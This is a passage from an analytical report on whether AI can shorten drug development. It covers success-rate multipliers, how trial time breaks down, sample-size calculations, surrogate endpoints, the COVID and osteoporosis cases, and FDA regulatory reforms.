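In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025), Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested seven such AI models against simple rules. One task was to predict the effect of altering two genes at once. None of the models beat the rule of adding up the effects of altering each gene separately. This is a serious weakness, because a model that captured how cells work should outperform addition most clearly when the two changes interact.

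The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is a poor guide to what powerful AI could do with much more data. A higher score on this kind of benchmark would be only a first step, because the models predict gene activity in cells in a dish, usually over a few days. A drug developer needs to know whether a patient with several diseases will be better off after two years, and gene activity in a dish may correlate only weakly with that outcome.

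### Learning from people

Ruxandra Teslo argues in the Asimov Press essay that AI can't make near-certain predictions without much more data from people. She distinguishes large Phase 3 trials, which mainly confirm that a drug works, from small early trials, which teach researchers how a disease and a drug behave in the body. Most AI systems for drug development learn mainly from data on cells and animals. To predict results in people, they need detailed measurements from many early trials, so their predictions can improve only as fast as those trials produce data.

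Axios reports a similar worry among investors. Some sceptics think the failure rate could stay near 90% unless developers take more account, before trials begin, of how people respond and how much they differ. Optimists reply that AI will generate the data it needs. Brendan Smith, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, hopes that more candidates will mean both "more shots on goal" and more data to train models that raise the odds of success. Amodei goes further and expects AI to invent better ways of measuring living things.

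The optimists are right that human data doesn't always require a new trial. The genetic studies behind the 2.6 figure used natural genetic differences between people and the records of past trials. Hospitals hold tissue samples and medical records, and companies hold results from thousands of failed drugs, though Teslo notes in her osteoporosis example that such data is scattered among many owners. An AI could learn a lot from these sources within months if it had access.

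But existing records are weakest for drugs that do something new, because nobody has yet seen how people respond to them. Teslo's argument therefore applies most strongly to the treatments that the boldest forecasts depend on. It gives reason to expect the success rate to rise in steps, as each round of early trials produces results, and little reason to think the rate can't rise at all.

### Success-rate multipliers to enter

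These values are assumptions about powerful AI, with the evidence above as a guide. Review stays at 90.6% in all of them.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Overall success | Multiplier | Phase 3 trials needed, relative to today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 52% | 29% | 58% | 7.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Low | 75% | 29% | 58% | 11% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Middle | 75% | 50% | 58% | 20% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| High | 80% | 80% | 80% | 46% | 6 | 4.3 |

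The low value applies if the whole industry matches the Phase 1 success rate of today's AI programmes but AI doesn't help identify which targets matter. Someone who thinks the Phase 1 advantage comes entirely from easier targets would enter 1 instead. The middle value adds a Phase 2 success rate close to Pfizer's, which gives a result in line with the gains from genetic evidence and with AstraZeneca's record.

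The high value is right only if AI can predict human biology far better than any existing method, across many diseases. An AI that outperforms top experts might conceivably do this, but no drug programme has yet provided evidence for it. Anyone who enters 6 should also assume it applies only later, because the AI would first have to learn from several rounds of early trials.

The multiplier applies only to candidates that companies choose using the better predictions. Drugs already in trials when powerful AI arrives keep roughly their old odds of success, although AI might help companies abandon the hopeless ones sooner. Phase 2 results for drugs against new targets would be the earliest good evidence for raising the multiplier from its low value to its middle one. Another high Phase 1 success rate would not be good evidence for this, because even 100% success in Phase 1 would give a multiplier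 of only 1.9.

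## How much of a clinical trial's length can be removed

Better drug candidates still have to go through human trials, which take 8 of the 14 years on the reference path, more than any other stage. Part of that time is spent on contracts, paperwork and finding patients, and AI or better management could remove a lot of that part. The rest is spent giving patients the drug and waiting to see what happens to them.

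### Where the 8 years go

Phase 1 takes about 2.3 years, Phase 2 takes 3.6 and Phase 3 takes 3.3, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. The total is 9.2 years, slightly more than the reference path allows.

Each phase repeats the same steps. A company signs up hospitals and clinics as trial sites, and the sites recruit patients, treat them and follow them afterwards. Statisticians then clean and analyse the data, and the company decides whether to pay for the next phase. The published figures for these steps come from different trials and often overlap, so the division below is an assumption that roughly fits them. The third column applies only reported savings.

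| Part of the 8 years | Today | With reported savings | Where the saving comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 12 months | 5 | Every site becomes as fast as the best tenth |
| Recruitment | 40 | 35 | Sites enrol 15% more patients a month |
| Treatment | 14 | 14 | None |
| Follow-up after treatment | 10 | 10 | None |
| Analysis and closing | 12 | 10 | AI makes the tasks 18% faster |
| Other gaps between phases | 8 | 8 | None |
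| Total | 96 months | 82 | |

The reported savings would cut the trials from 8 years to 6.8.

*Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance* examined site start-up times in nine large heart trials that began between 2004 and 2012. The median site took 255 days to enrol its first patient. Signing the contract took 143 days and getting regulatory approval took 132, with some overlap. The fastest tenth of sites took 106 days in total, without any AI. An AI could draft the contract in minutes, but the hospital's lawyers would still have to agree to it.

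Recruitment is the longest part of a trial and the part with the most developed AI tools. TrialGPT, a system that compares patients' records with a trial's entry rules, cut screening time by 42.6% in a user study. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* notes that nobody has yet shown the same gain in routine work at a trial site. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* describes RECTIFIER, which checked heart-failure patients against 13 criteria with 97.9–100% accuracy, compared with 91.7–100% for trained staff.

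Faster screening may not speed up recruitment, because trials still need enough patients who live near a site and agree to take part. McKinsey's *Unlocking peak operational performance in clinical development with artificial intelligence* reports that AI can raise enrolment by 10–20%, partly by finding better sites. The table uses the middle of that range, though McKinsey advises drug companies on such projects. A Tufts University research centre estimated in August 2026 that AI agents could shorten clinical development by about 18 weeks, mostly through faster enrolment (Clinical Trials Arena's *AI can deliver gains of $21m per drug development programme*; also covered in Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials*, 2026). Eighteen weeks is about 4% of 8 years.

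The 18% figure for analysis comes from 36 examples in Applied Clinical Trials and accounts for the time people spent checking the AI's work. But companies reported the examples themselves, and the biggest savings were in preparing documents for regulators. At one French children's hospital, companies took an average of 9.6 months after the last patient's last visit to close a trial, according to *Analysis of Paediatric Clinical Trial Characteristics and Activity Over 23 Years*, though the results may be ready before then.

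Companies have recently shortened the gaps between trials, but only back to normal. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) put them at 17 months per drug in 2024, down from 32 months in 2022, after the pandemic. The IQVIA Institute reports that they grew by 3 months in 2025, to 20 months, which matches the table's 12 months of start-up plus 8 months of other gaps. An IQVIA executive writing in Applied Clinical Trials hopes that AI will help companies prepare the next trial while the current one is still running. According to Roland, AI has so far had an effect on success rates but "not on overall speed or efficiency".

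### The dispute over one-year trials

Amodei attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to drugs that don't work very well. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has significant side effects, so showing whether the drug is worth taking requires a trial with a huge number of patients. He expects drugs that work really well to move through trials much faster, and thinks a timeline of about one year from start to finish is compatible with his forecast.

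In Asimov Press, Teslo distinguishes a trial's chance of success from its speed. She argues that no matter how good the drug is, a company still has to recruit 1,000 patients at ten sites, ship the drug to them at the right temperature and wait for their bodies to react. She attributes the one-year figure to a 2026 interview with Amodei. But in the official transcript, the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, says "suppose it takes a year", and Amodei says only that trials will go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast". The figure does appear in Amodei's 2024 essay, so the misattribution changes little.

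Teslo and Amodei are partly talking about different qualities of a drug, its chance of working and the size of its effect when it does work. Teslo is right that a higher chance of working does little to shorten a trial. A drug that is certain to cut deaths by 10% still needs an enormous trial to prove it. Amodei's argument depends on drugs having larger effects, and a standard formula shows how much difference that makes.

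### How many deaths a trial has to observe

Suppose a trial randomly assigns half its patients to a new drug and compares how long the two groups survive. The number of deaths it has to observe is

d = 4(1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio, the death rate in the treated group divided by the death rate in the other group at any moment. An HR of 0.8 means the drug cuts the death rate by 20%, and an HR of 1 means it does nothing. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The 4 applies when the groups are equal in size.

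The numerator is always about 31.4. For an HR of 0.8, ln HR is −0.223 and its square is 0.0498, so the trial needs about 630 deaths. For an HR of 0.3, it needs about 22. The last two columns convert deaths into numbers of patients, assuming that 10% or 1% of untreated patients die each year.

| Cut in the death rate | HR | Deaths needed | Patients for a one-year trial, 10% death rate | Patients for a one-year trial, 1% death rate |
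|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 2,830 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 630 | 7,000 | 70,000 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 66 | 880 | 8,800 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 22 | 340 | 3,400 |

This supports Amodei. A trial of a drug that cuts deaths by 70% needs about 1/29 as many deaths as a trial of one that cuts them by 20%, and a company could recruit 340 patients far sooner than 7,000. But the result would be imprecise. With 22 deaths, the 95% confidence interval around a hazard ratio of 0.3 runs from about 0.13 to 0.69, so doctors would know that the drug works but not whether it prevents a third of deaths or most of them.

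The formula also assumes that the drug works from the first day and that its effect stays constant. A drug that slowly clears arteries might prevent no deaths in its first two years, in which case a one-year trial would show no reduction in deaths, however many people took part.

Past drugs show a smaller gain in speed. Wong, Mooghali and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times*, examined 340 drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2022. Clinical development took a median of 7.2 years for drugs in no special programme and 5.2 years for drugs with the "breakthrough" label, which the FDA gives when early results look much better than existing treatment. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* found that cancer drugs for patients with a particular biological marker took 4.9 years, compared with 7.8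 for other cancer drugs.

Trials also seem to be shorter when the biology is better understood. *Timelines of translational science* found that drugs spent an average of 8.5 years in trials if the science behind them was mature when testing began and 11.5 years if it wasn't. Even a very fast case, the cancer drug adagrasib, took 2.9 years, according to *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*.

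Promising drugs tend to move through trials two or three years faster. Some of that difference comes from the diseases they treat and the quicker measurements regulators accept for them. But few drugs today cut deaths by 70%, so we can't tell from these records how quickly a real cure would get through.

A higher chance of success can also save some time, despite Teslo's distinction. Today 71% of drugs fail in Phase 2, so a company that prepares for Phase 3 before Phase 2 ends usually wastes the money. If 80% succeeded, preparing early would make sense for most drugs, and much of the gap between the phases would disappear.

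### What a large effect does not shorten

A trial also has to look for harm, and rare side effects are just as hard to detect when a drug works well. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, because at that rate there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no cases. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 people.

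In the 340-patient trial above, only 170 people take the drug. If none of them has a stroke, the trial rules out only stroke rates above about 1 in 57. Approving a drug on this evidence may be acceptable for patients who would otherwise die within a year. It would be reckless for a preventive pill, because if 100 million healthy people took it, a side effect in 1 person in 1,000 would harm 100,000 of them.

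Enrolling more patients in a trial doesn't reveal harms that take years to develop. A drug that causes cancer after five years would look safe in a one-year trial of any size.

The benefit may also be slow to appear. Drugs for high blood pressure or thinning bones are meant to prevent a stroke or fracture that might be ten years away. Patients with these conditions often feel well already, so feeling well after three months of treatment doesn't show that the drug works. One reader of Asimov Press argues that if a miracle drug leaves every patient perfectly healthy within months, nobody will need a 15-year study to know that it works. This is a good argument for diseases that make people visibly ill.

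### The COVID vaccine trials

Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines for COVID as an example of fast trials. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer on 16 March 2020, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use on 18 December, nine months later. Pfizer and BioNTech began their large trial on 27 July and had the final result by 18 November. About 43,500 people took part, and half of them received a placebo. Of the 170 who caught COVID at least a week after the second dose, 162 were in the placebo group and 8 were in the vaccine group, which is an efficacy of 95%.

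With an effect that large, the formula would require only about four cases. The trial continued until many more had occurred, partly to measure the efficacy precisely.

Several other things made the trials fast. Scientists had studied mRNA and coronaviruses for years. Companies overlapped the trial phases, and governments took on much of the financial risk. Volunteers were plentiful, and the virus was spreading so quickly that about 0.7% of the placebo group fell ill within a few months. If infections had been a tenth as common, the same trial would have needed roughly ten times as many people or ten times as long to record 170 cases.

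The FDA also wanted a median of two months of safety data after the second dose, no matter how effective the vaccine was. Even so, the trials were too small to reveal myocarditis, a rare inflammation of the heart muscle that occurs after vaccination, mostly in young men. Doctors recognised it only after millions of people had received the vaccines.

Amodei thinks the vaccines arguably deserved approval in about two months. That would have been mid-May 2020, before either large trial had begun. Regulators would have had to rely on antibody levels in a small number of volunteers, unless the companies had started their large trials almost immediately.

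### The RECOVERY trial

RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for people in hospital with COVID, was fast even though its best-known drug had only a modest effect. Researchers at the University of Oxford enrolled the first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after drafting the plan, and announced on 16 June that the steroid dexamethasone saved lives. In the published results, 22.9% of the 2,104 patients who received dexamethasone had died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 who received only the usual care. Among patients on ventilators, the figures were 29.3% and 41.4%.

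Dexamethasone cut the overall death rate by about 17%. By the formula, detecting an effect of that size takes about 900 deaths, and the comparison included almost 1,600. The RECOVERY trial recorded these deaths within months because about 175 hospitals took part, doctors only had to fill in short forms, and the main outcome was whether the patient was alive after 28 days. The researchers got much of the follow-up from existing health records.

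RECOVERY therefore weakens Amodei's explanation for slow trials. A trial of a drug with a modest effect can give a clear answer in three months if thousands of patients join quickly and the outcome is known soon after treatment. RECOVERY also supports Teslo's emphasis on organisation and shows how much time better organisation could save without AI.

The conditions were unusually favourable, though. The patients were already in hospital, and many died within a month. Doctors had used dexamethasone for decades and knew its side effects, so the trial didn't need the Phase 1 or the long safety study that a new molecule would have needed.

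### Osteoporosis

Teslo tests her argument on osteoporosis. The disease has a good animal model and drugs for it have a high success rate, but a Phase 3 trial still typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people, lasts three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Fractures are fairly rare even among people at high risk, and they also depend on chance events such as falls, so researchers have to wait for enough fractures to happen.

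Existing drugs make this worse because patients at high risk can already get treatment that partly works. A trial of a new drug has to show that it prevents still more fractures, and detecting that smaller difference takes a bigger trial. If AI produces many good drugs for the same disease, trials of the later ones will have the same problem.

Merck's drug odanacatib shows how such a large trial can reveal a safety risk. Institute for Progress' *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years* reports that the programme enrolled more than 16,000 women, lasted 12 years and cost about $1.6 billion in today's money. The drug met its goals for preventing fractures, but Merck abandoned it because a later safety analysis showed a higher risk of stroke.

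Osteoporosis trials are strong evidence that a high success rate doesn't make trials short. They are weaker evidence against Amodei's argument, because a trial of a drug that prevented 90% of fractures would show the benefit after very few fractures. The trial would still need to be large enough to detect an increase in strokes.

### Surrogate endpoints

A surrogate endpoint could remove much of the waiting. It is a quicker measurement, such as blood pressure, that regulators accept in place of the outcome patients care about, such as a stroke. Researchers can measure every patient's blood pressure within months, but most patients will never have a stroke, so a trial that uses the surrogate can be smaller as well as shorter. The FDA estimates that accelerated approval, which often relies on surrogate endpoints, has brought cancer drugs to patients a median of 3.4 years earlier, according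 to AgencyIQ's *The next chapter in the ctDNA story*.

Shorter trials also attract investment. *Proxy Praxis* (Institute for Progress, 2025) cites a study comparing blood cancers, where the FDA uses surrogates in 92% of approvals, with solid tumours, where it uses them in 53%. Private investment in blood cancers was 112% higher. The study estimated that each year taken off the time to market raises research investment by 7–23%. A good surrogate can therefore lead to more new treatments as well as shorten the wait for each one.

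Researchers first have to show that the surrogate works. For bone density, this means showing across many randomised trials that the drugs that increase it most also prevent the most fractures. It isn't enough to show that people with denser bones have fewer fractures.

In 2013, a group of academics set out to show this for bone density. Doctors had measured it since the 1980s and nearly every osteoporosis trial had recorded it, so the group needed no new experiments. They still needed until 2018 to gather and analyse data on more than 150,000 people in 50 trials, because the data was spread across many companies and universities, each with its own legal conditions. Some datasets had changed owners in mergers, and the researchers had to track them down. They did the work alongside their normal jobs, on a total budget of about $2 million. The FDA's process took the next seven years.

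The analysis found that at least one measure of bone density explained more than 65% of the variation in how well treatments prevented spine fractures, and the same was true for fractures elsewhere. The comparable figure is 58% for diastolic blood pressure as a surrogate for stroke, which regulators have long accepted.

The FDA (2025) qualified bone density on 19 December 2025, 12 years after the project began. AI might have done the statistics in days, but that would have saved little time unless the data's owners had also released the data sooner.

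The Institute for Progress expects trials based on bone density to need 500 to 1,000 patients, last less than 18 months and cost under $100 million. That duration seems too short, because the FDA qualified the change in hip density after 24 months as the measure. With recruitment and analysis, such a trial would probably take about three years. *Treatment-Related Changes in Total Hip Bone Mineral Density* (2025) reports that changes at 12 months were also strongly linked to fracture risk, so a later version of the measure might save another year.

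### Surrogates that misled

In an earlier trial, fluoride increased bone density but didn't prevent fractures, because it changed the bone's chemistry and made it brittle. The Institute for Progress argues that fluoride was an exception, since nearly all other osteoporosis drugs work through the body's own process of renewing bone. An AI that invents drugs with entirely new mechanisms would produce more exceptions, so bone density would predict fractures least reliably for the most original drugs.

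A surrogate can also be reliable in one disease and much less reliable in another. The time before a tumour starts growing again predicts survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer. The FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth, then withdrew the approval when later studies found no effect on survival.

In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared amyloid from the brain, even though earlier amyloid drugs had failed. Three of the agency's advisers resigned in protest, and the manufacturer later took the drug off the market.

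Many surrogates in use have little evidence behind them. *Proxy Praxis* cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published analysis linking a treatment's effect on the surrogate to its effect on patients. Only 3 of the other 15 showed a consistently strong link.

Even a perfect surrogate measures only a drug's benefit. If Merck had tested odanacatib in 1,000 women using bone density, the drug would probably have reached the market quickly, and doctors would have learned about the stroke risk only after prescribing it.

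### Why ageing is the hardest case

Every obstacle above applies to a treatment for ageing. The people who would gain most are healthy when they start taking it, so even rare harms matter. The benefit takes decades to appear in full, and regulators have not accepted a surrogate measure for it. Teslo expects that proving an effect on death or on years of good health would require following many people for decades.

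Amodei largely agrees about the obstacle. He guesses that the most important missing tool is a reliable biomarker of ageing, one that a treatment can't improve without slowing ageing. A US government programme called PROSPR is trying to qualify "intrinsic capacity", a score that combines movement, thinking, mood, vitality and the senses, as a surrogate. But validating a surrogate requires treatments that change the real outcome, and nobody has yet shown that a drug slows human ageing. Validating bone density took 12 years even though all the data already existed, so the Institute for Progress thinks a new measure could take decades.

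Researchers could avoid some of the wait by testing the treatment in very old people. Suppose 6% of untreated 80-year-olds die each year. By the formula, a trial of a drug that cut their death rate by 20% would need about 3,900 participants for three years, and a trial of one that cut it by 70% would need fewer than 600 for one year. Such a trial is feasible, so "decades" is too pessimistic as the minimum wait for any ageing drug.

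A short trial in 80-year-olds would test only whether a treatment helps people who are already old. It could miss a treatment that prevents damage at 50 but does nothing for damage that already exists at 80. It also couldn't confirm Amodei's forecast of 150-year lifespans, because an 80-year-old would have to live another 70 years to reach that age.

### Trial durations to enter

Dividing the 8 years gives three values for the average treatment. "Low" means a low speedup, so it has the longest duration.

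In the low case, which removes the least time, clinical trials take 7 years, close to the 6.8 that the reported savings give. The middle case is 5 years and assumes that AI and better organisation halve everything except treatment and follow-up, which still take 24 months. The high case is 2.5 years: 10 months for recruitment, 6 for start-up, analysis and gaps, and 14 for treatment and follow-up, which requires good surrogate endpoints and overlapping phases.

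The table below is a better guide for a single disease. The second column gives the medians from Wong and colleagues for drugs with and without a special FDA programme, where available. Some of these groups contain fewer than ten drugs. The other columns are judgments based on how soon the outcome appears.

| Type of disease | Recent duration | Low speedup | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections | 7.7–8.0 years | 6.5 | 4 | 1 |
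| Cancer | 5.7–6.9 | 5.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Heart disease and diabetes | 5.4–7.5 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Brain diseases, including Alzheimer's | 5.2–7.5 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Osteoporosis | About 8–12, by assumption | 8 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Ageing | None | 20 | 12 | 5 |

One year is realistic only for an infection that is spreading widely, as COVID was. The osteoporosis estimate depends mainly on whether a company has to count fractures or can use bone density. For ageing, the low value applies if researchers first have to qualify a new surrogate endpoint, and the high value applies if the effect is so large that it shows quickly in the very old.

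Assuming one year for review and the discovery values given earlier, the whole path takes 12 years in the low case, 8 in the middle case and 4.5 in the high case.

Trial capacity needs a separate value. Only about 7% of adults with cancer join treatment trials, according to *Translating evidence into practice*, so enrolment could grow. A low multiplier of 1.15 matches the increase in enrolment from better site selection. A middle value of 3 would mean about 21% of cancer patients take part and enrolment rises similarly for other diseases. A high value of 9 also requires the average trial to shrink to a third of its current size, which is possible only if most new drugs have much larger effects than today's.

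## What regulators add and what reform could remove

In the reference path, regulators spend one year examining the results of finished trials. They also affect the 8 years before that, because companies design trials to produce the evidence regulators require.

### Review time and evidence time

FDA review time has fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, according to OpenAI. That year, Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to pay for reviewers. But the average length of trials rose from 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 in 2014–2018. Instant review would now shorten the 14-year path by only about 6%, so most of the time regulators could save would come from changing the evidence they require.

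| Step | What happens | Time it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to begin | The FDA examines a company's application to test a new drug in people, called an IND | The FDA has 30 days to object, but preparing the application takes much longer |
| Ethics review | A board checks the risks to volunteers and what the company tells them | Usually weeks |
| Advice on endpoints | The company asks the FDA what its later trials should measure | Little directly, but the answer can add years to Phase 3 |
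| Approval | The FDA examines all the data and decides | About 10 months |
| Safety monitoring | Doctors and companies report side effects, and the FDA can add warnings or withdraw the drug | None before patients get the drug |

Some of the 8 years of trials would remain even without regulators, because a company would still have to find the right dose, and doctors and insurers would still want proof that the drug works.

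### Starting human trials in the US, Australia and China

Pennic (2026) reports that American companies take an average of 380 days from requesting a first meeting with the FDA to submitting an investigational new drug application (IND). Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) puts the figure for China at 220 days. The 380 days end before the FDA's 30-day review begins, and companies spend many of them manufacturing the drug and finishing animal tests, so clearer instructions could save only some of them.

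Australia lets most early trials start once an ethics committee has approved them. The company notifies the regulator, which can inspect the trial or stop it but doesn't repeat the scientific review. Trials there begin within 70 days of the final trial plan, according to *Operation TrialBlazer*, a reform plan from the US health department (HHS). Those 70 days start when most of the preparation is over, so dividing 380 by 70 would exaggerate Australia's advantage. In Asimov Press, Teslo estimates from informal interviews with people in the industry that Australian sites start giving patients drugs about twice as fast as American ones.

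China still requires its regulator's permission to start a trial, but it has shortened the wait. Since September 2025, qualifying innovative drugs can get a decision within 30 working days instead of the standard 60. In 2024 China registered over 7,100 trials, 39% of the world total and more than the United States. Low costs and large numbers of patients also attract trials to China, so the rules explain only part of the growth in trials there.

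The US government responded in June 2026 with Operation TrialBlazer. It includes a pilot programme for faster INDs, for which the FDA accepted requests until 30 October 2026, so there are no results yet. The law firm Spencer Fane says in *Operation Trailblazer Launches to Restore U.S. Leadership to Clinical Trials* that clearer expectations could shorten early trial timelines by 6 to 12 months. But in Bilodeau's *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays* (2026), Francisco Beca of QuantHealth, a company that uses AI to plan trials, says that companies often design their trials badly, which faster regulation doesn't fix.

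A faster start would also give AI the human data it needs sooner.

### Priority vouchers

The largest recent cut in review time came from the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which the FDA announced in June 2025. It aimed to shorten reviews from 10–12 months to 1–2 months for drugs that served national priorities, such as meeting large unmet needs or lowering prices. Reviewers read each part of an application as it arrived, and a panel of specialists then discussed their recommendations with the agency's leaders.

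The FDA awarded vouchers to 22 drugs and has approved 12 of them, several at least eight months sooner than usual, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). One is enlicitide, the first cholesterol pill that blocks the protein PCSK9. But the vouchers didn't cause all of the speed, since the agency approved daraxonrasib, a voucher drug for pancreatic cancer, in about the time it usually takes for breakthrough cancer drugs.

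The results show that the FDA can review a few chosen drugs very quickly, but not that it could do so for every application. Critics suspected that the agency favoured companies that had met President Trump's demands on prices. Peter Stein, a former head of the agency's Office of New Drugs, called the short timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*.

The FDA has awarded no vouchers since Commissioner Marty Makary left in May 2026. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the programme, which HHS denies. The agency also seems to have stopped publishing its rejection letters (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). Other companies could have learned from those letters what kind of evidence isn't good enough.

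### One pivotal trial instead of two

In February 2026 Makary and his deputy Vinay Prasad announced that the FDA would lower its default requirement from two pivotal trials, the large trials on which an approval rests, to one plus supporting evidence. AJMC's *FDA Will Require Only 1 Study to Approve New Drugs* (2026) presented the change as a way to speed up approvals.

The single-trial policy changes less than the announcement suggested. The law has allowed approval based on one trial and supporting evidence since 1997, as Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* points out. More than half of the drugs approved in 2020 relied on a single pivotal trial, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*. The policy is unlikely to bring the surge in drug development that Makary predicted, according to BioCentury's *FDA’s prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026). Companies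 often run their two pivotal trials at the same time, so dropping one reduces cost and the number of volunteers needed more than it shortens development.

The second trial reduces the risk that a useless drug passes by chance. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in one trial that uses the standard statistical test, and about a 0.06% chance of doing so in two. The benefit of the second trial depends on what share of the tested drugs work. The table assumes that each trial detects a working drug 80% of the time.

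| Share of tested drugs that work | Useless drugs among those that pass one trial | Useless drugs among those that pass two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.8% | 0.02% |

If 80% of the drugs tested worked, one successful trial would be about as reliable a sign that a drug works as two are when only 10% work. This is a good argument for requiring fewer trials of AI-designed drugs, but only after trials have shown that most of them work. The calculation also leaves out safety, and a second trial helps to find harms because more people take the drug.

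The number of studies behind each FDA approval of a novel drug has already fallen. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that the decline came after 2016 and warns that it may weaken the evidence for safety and effectiveness.

### Individual gene therapies, animal tests and AI reviewers

Some gene therapies treat a mutation that only a handful of people have, so a randomised trial is impossible. The FDA published draft guidance for such treatments in February 2026, as Troutman's *FDA Announces a Single Pivotal Trial as the New Default Standard* (2026) reports. Under this "plausible mechanism" approach, a developer would show that the treatment corrects the known genetic fault and that patients then improve. The legal position is still unsettled. In July, acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas said that earlier journal articles by FDA leaders on the subject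 were not official policy, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*. The approach could save years for patients with rare diseases, but it would have little effect on total deaths unless developers could extend it to common diseases.

In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out required animal tests for antibodies and some other treatments, using AI models and lab-grown human tissue instead (BioSpace, *HHS Debuts Unprecedented Initiative to Restore American Leadership in Clinical Trials*). Draft guidance from June 2026 describes how companies can use computer models to choose the first dose to test in people (RAPS, *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development*). Any time saved would be in the discovery and preclinical stage.

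The agency began using AI in its own reviews in May 2025. That December it qualified its first AI tool for drug development, AIM-NASH, which helps researchers assess liver disease in trials. A perfect AI reviewer could save at most the 9.9 months that review takes now, but AI review could become more valuable if applications rise sharply.

### Amodei's proposal

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that regulators should prepare for such a rise. He expects AI to produce more candidates, with larger benefits and fewer side effects, and entirely new types of treatment. The current system is built on the assumptions that most candidates don't work and that many are dangerous. He partly blames these assumptions for the 7 to 8 years a candidate typically spends in what he calls the regulatory pipeline, which includes the trials themselves. He thinks that without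 reform, AI will "jam or overload" the system.

A surge in applications could create a long backlog at the FDA. If the agency can review 60 new drugs a year and receives 180 applications a year, the backlog grows by 120 a year. After three years, 360 drugs are waiting, and a new application would wait six years for review. Higher fee income would let the agency hire more reviewers, but recruiting takes time, and it already has more than 1,000 open jobs after a mass departure of staff in 2025 (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

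Amodei wants regulators to decide now what would persuade them to accept AI methods, so they can adopt the methods as soon as they work. AI might predict how the body handles a drug, whether the drug is toxic and which dose is best. It might also help validate biomarkers and surrogate endpoints. He also proposes "more radical and flexible mechanisms for accelerated approval" for treatments that work surprisingly well, but says he doesn't want this to lead to useless or unsafe drugs.

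He also suggests synthetic control arms, which use records of similar patients in place of a placebo group. With enough good records, a trial might need only a quarter as many participants. But the recorded patients may have been sicker to begin with. If their death rate was 25% higher for that reason, a useless drug would seem to cut deaths by 20%. A drug that cut deaths by 70% would still stand out, so the method suits the very effective drugs that Amodei expects.

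Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, a drug developer who advises regulators, warn against accepting weaker proof because discovery is faster. They argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026) that each required study should resolve a specific uncertainty. For a biosimilar, a near copy of an existing biological drug, laboratory comparisons can sometimes replace a new effectiveness trial. For an Alzheimer's drug with a new, unproven target, they insist on a clinical trial even if a model strongly predicts that the drug will work. They also want developers to test their models against results in patients, not just against other models.

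Like Epstein and Niazi, Amodei would accept AI methods only once they work. They disagree mostly about drugs with no precedent. Amodei wants regulators to be less sceptical of surprising successes, while Epstein and Niazi think scepticism is most useful for new mechanisms. Epstein and Niazi have the better case until AI predictions for new targets have a record of success. Amodei also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells AI to drug developers.

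According to Transformer, Teslo wants more and faster early trials, while he wants trials to have fewer requirements. Her proposal has an advantage because it would produce the human data that his depends on.

### Early approvals that FDA later withdrew

Regulators can cause deaths by approving drugs too slowly or too quickly. If a drug would postpone 12,000 deaths a year, each month of unnecessary delay leads to 1,000 deaths that the drug would have postponed. Nobody can identify those patients, so people are more likely to blame regulators for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one. But a harmful drug can also do enormous damage. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated that the painkiller Vioxx caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States between 1999 and 2004. The FDA had approved Vioxx after a six-month priority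 review, though a longer review of the same trials might not have revealed the danger.

The best evidence on this trade-off comes from accelerated approval. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve a drug on a surrogate endpoint and ask for a confirmatory trial later (BioSpace, *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*). In a 2024 study in JAMA, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed 46 accelerated approvals for cancer from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown a benefit to patients for 43% of them, and companies or the FDA had withdrawn 22%.

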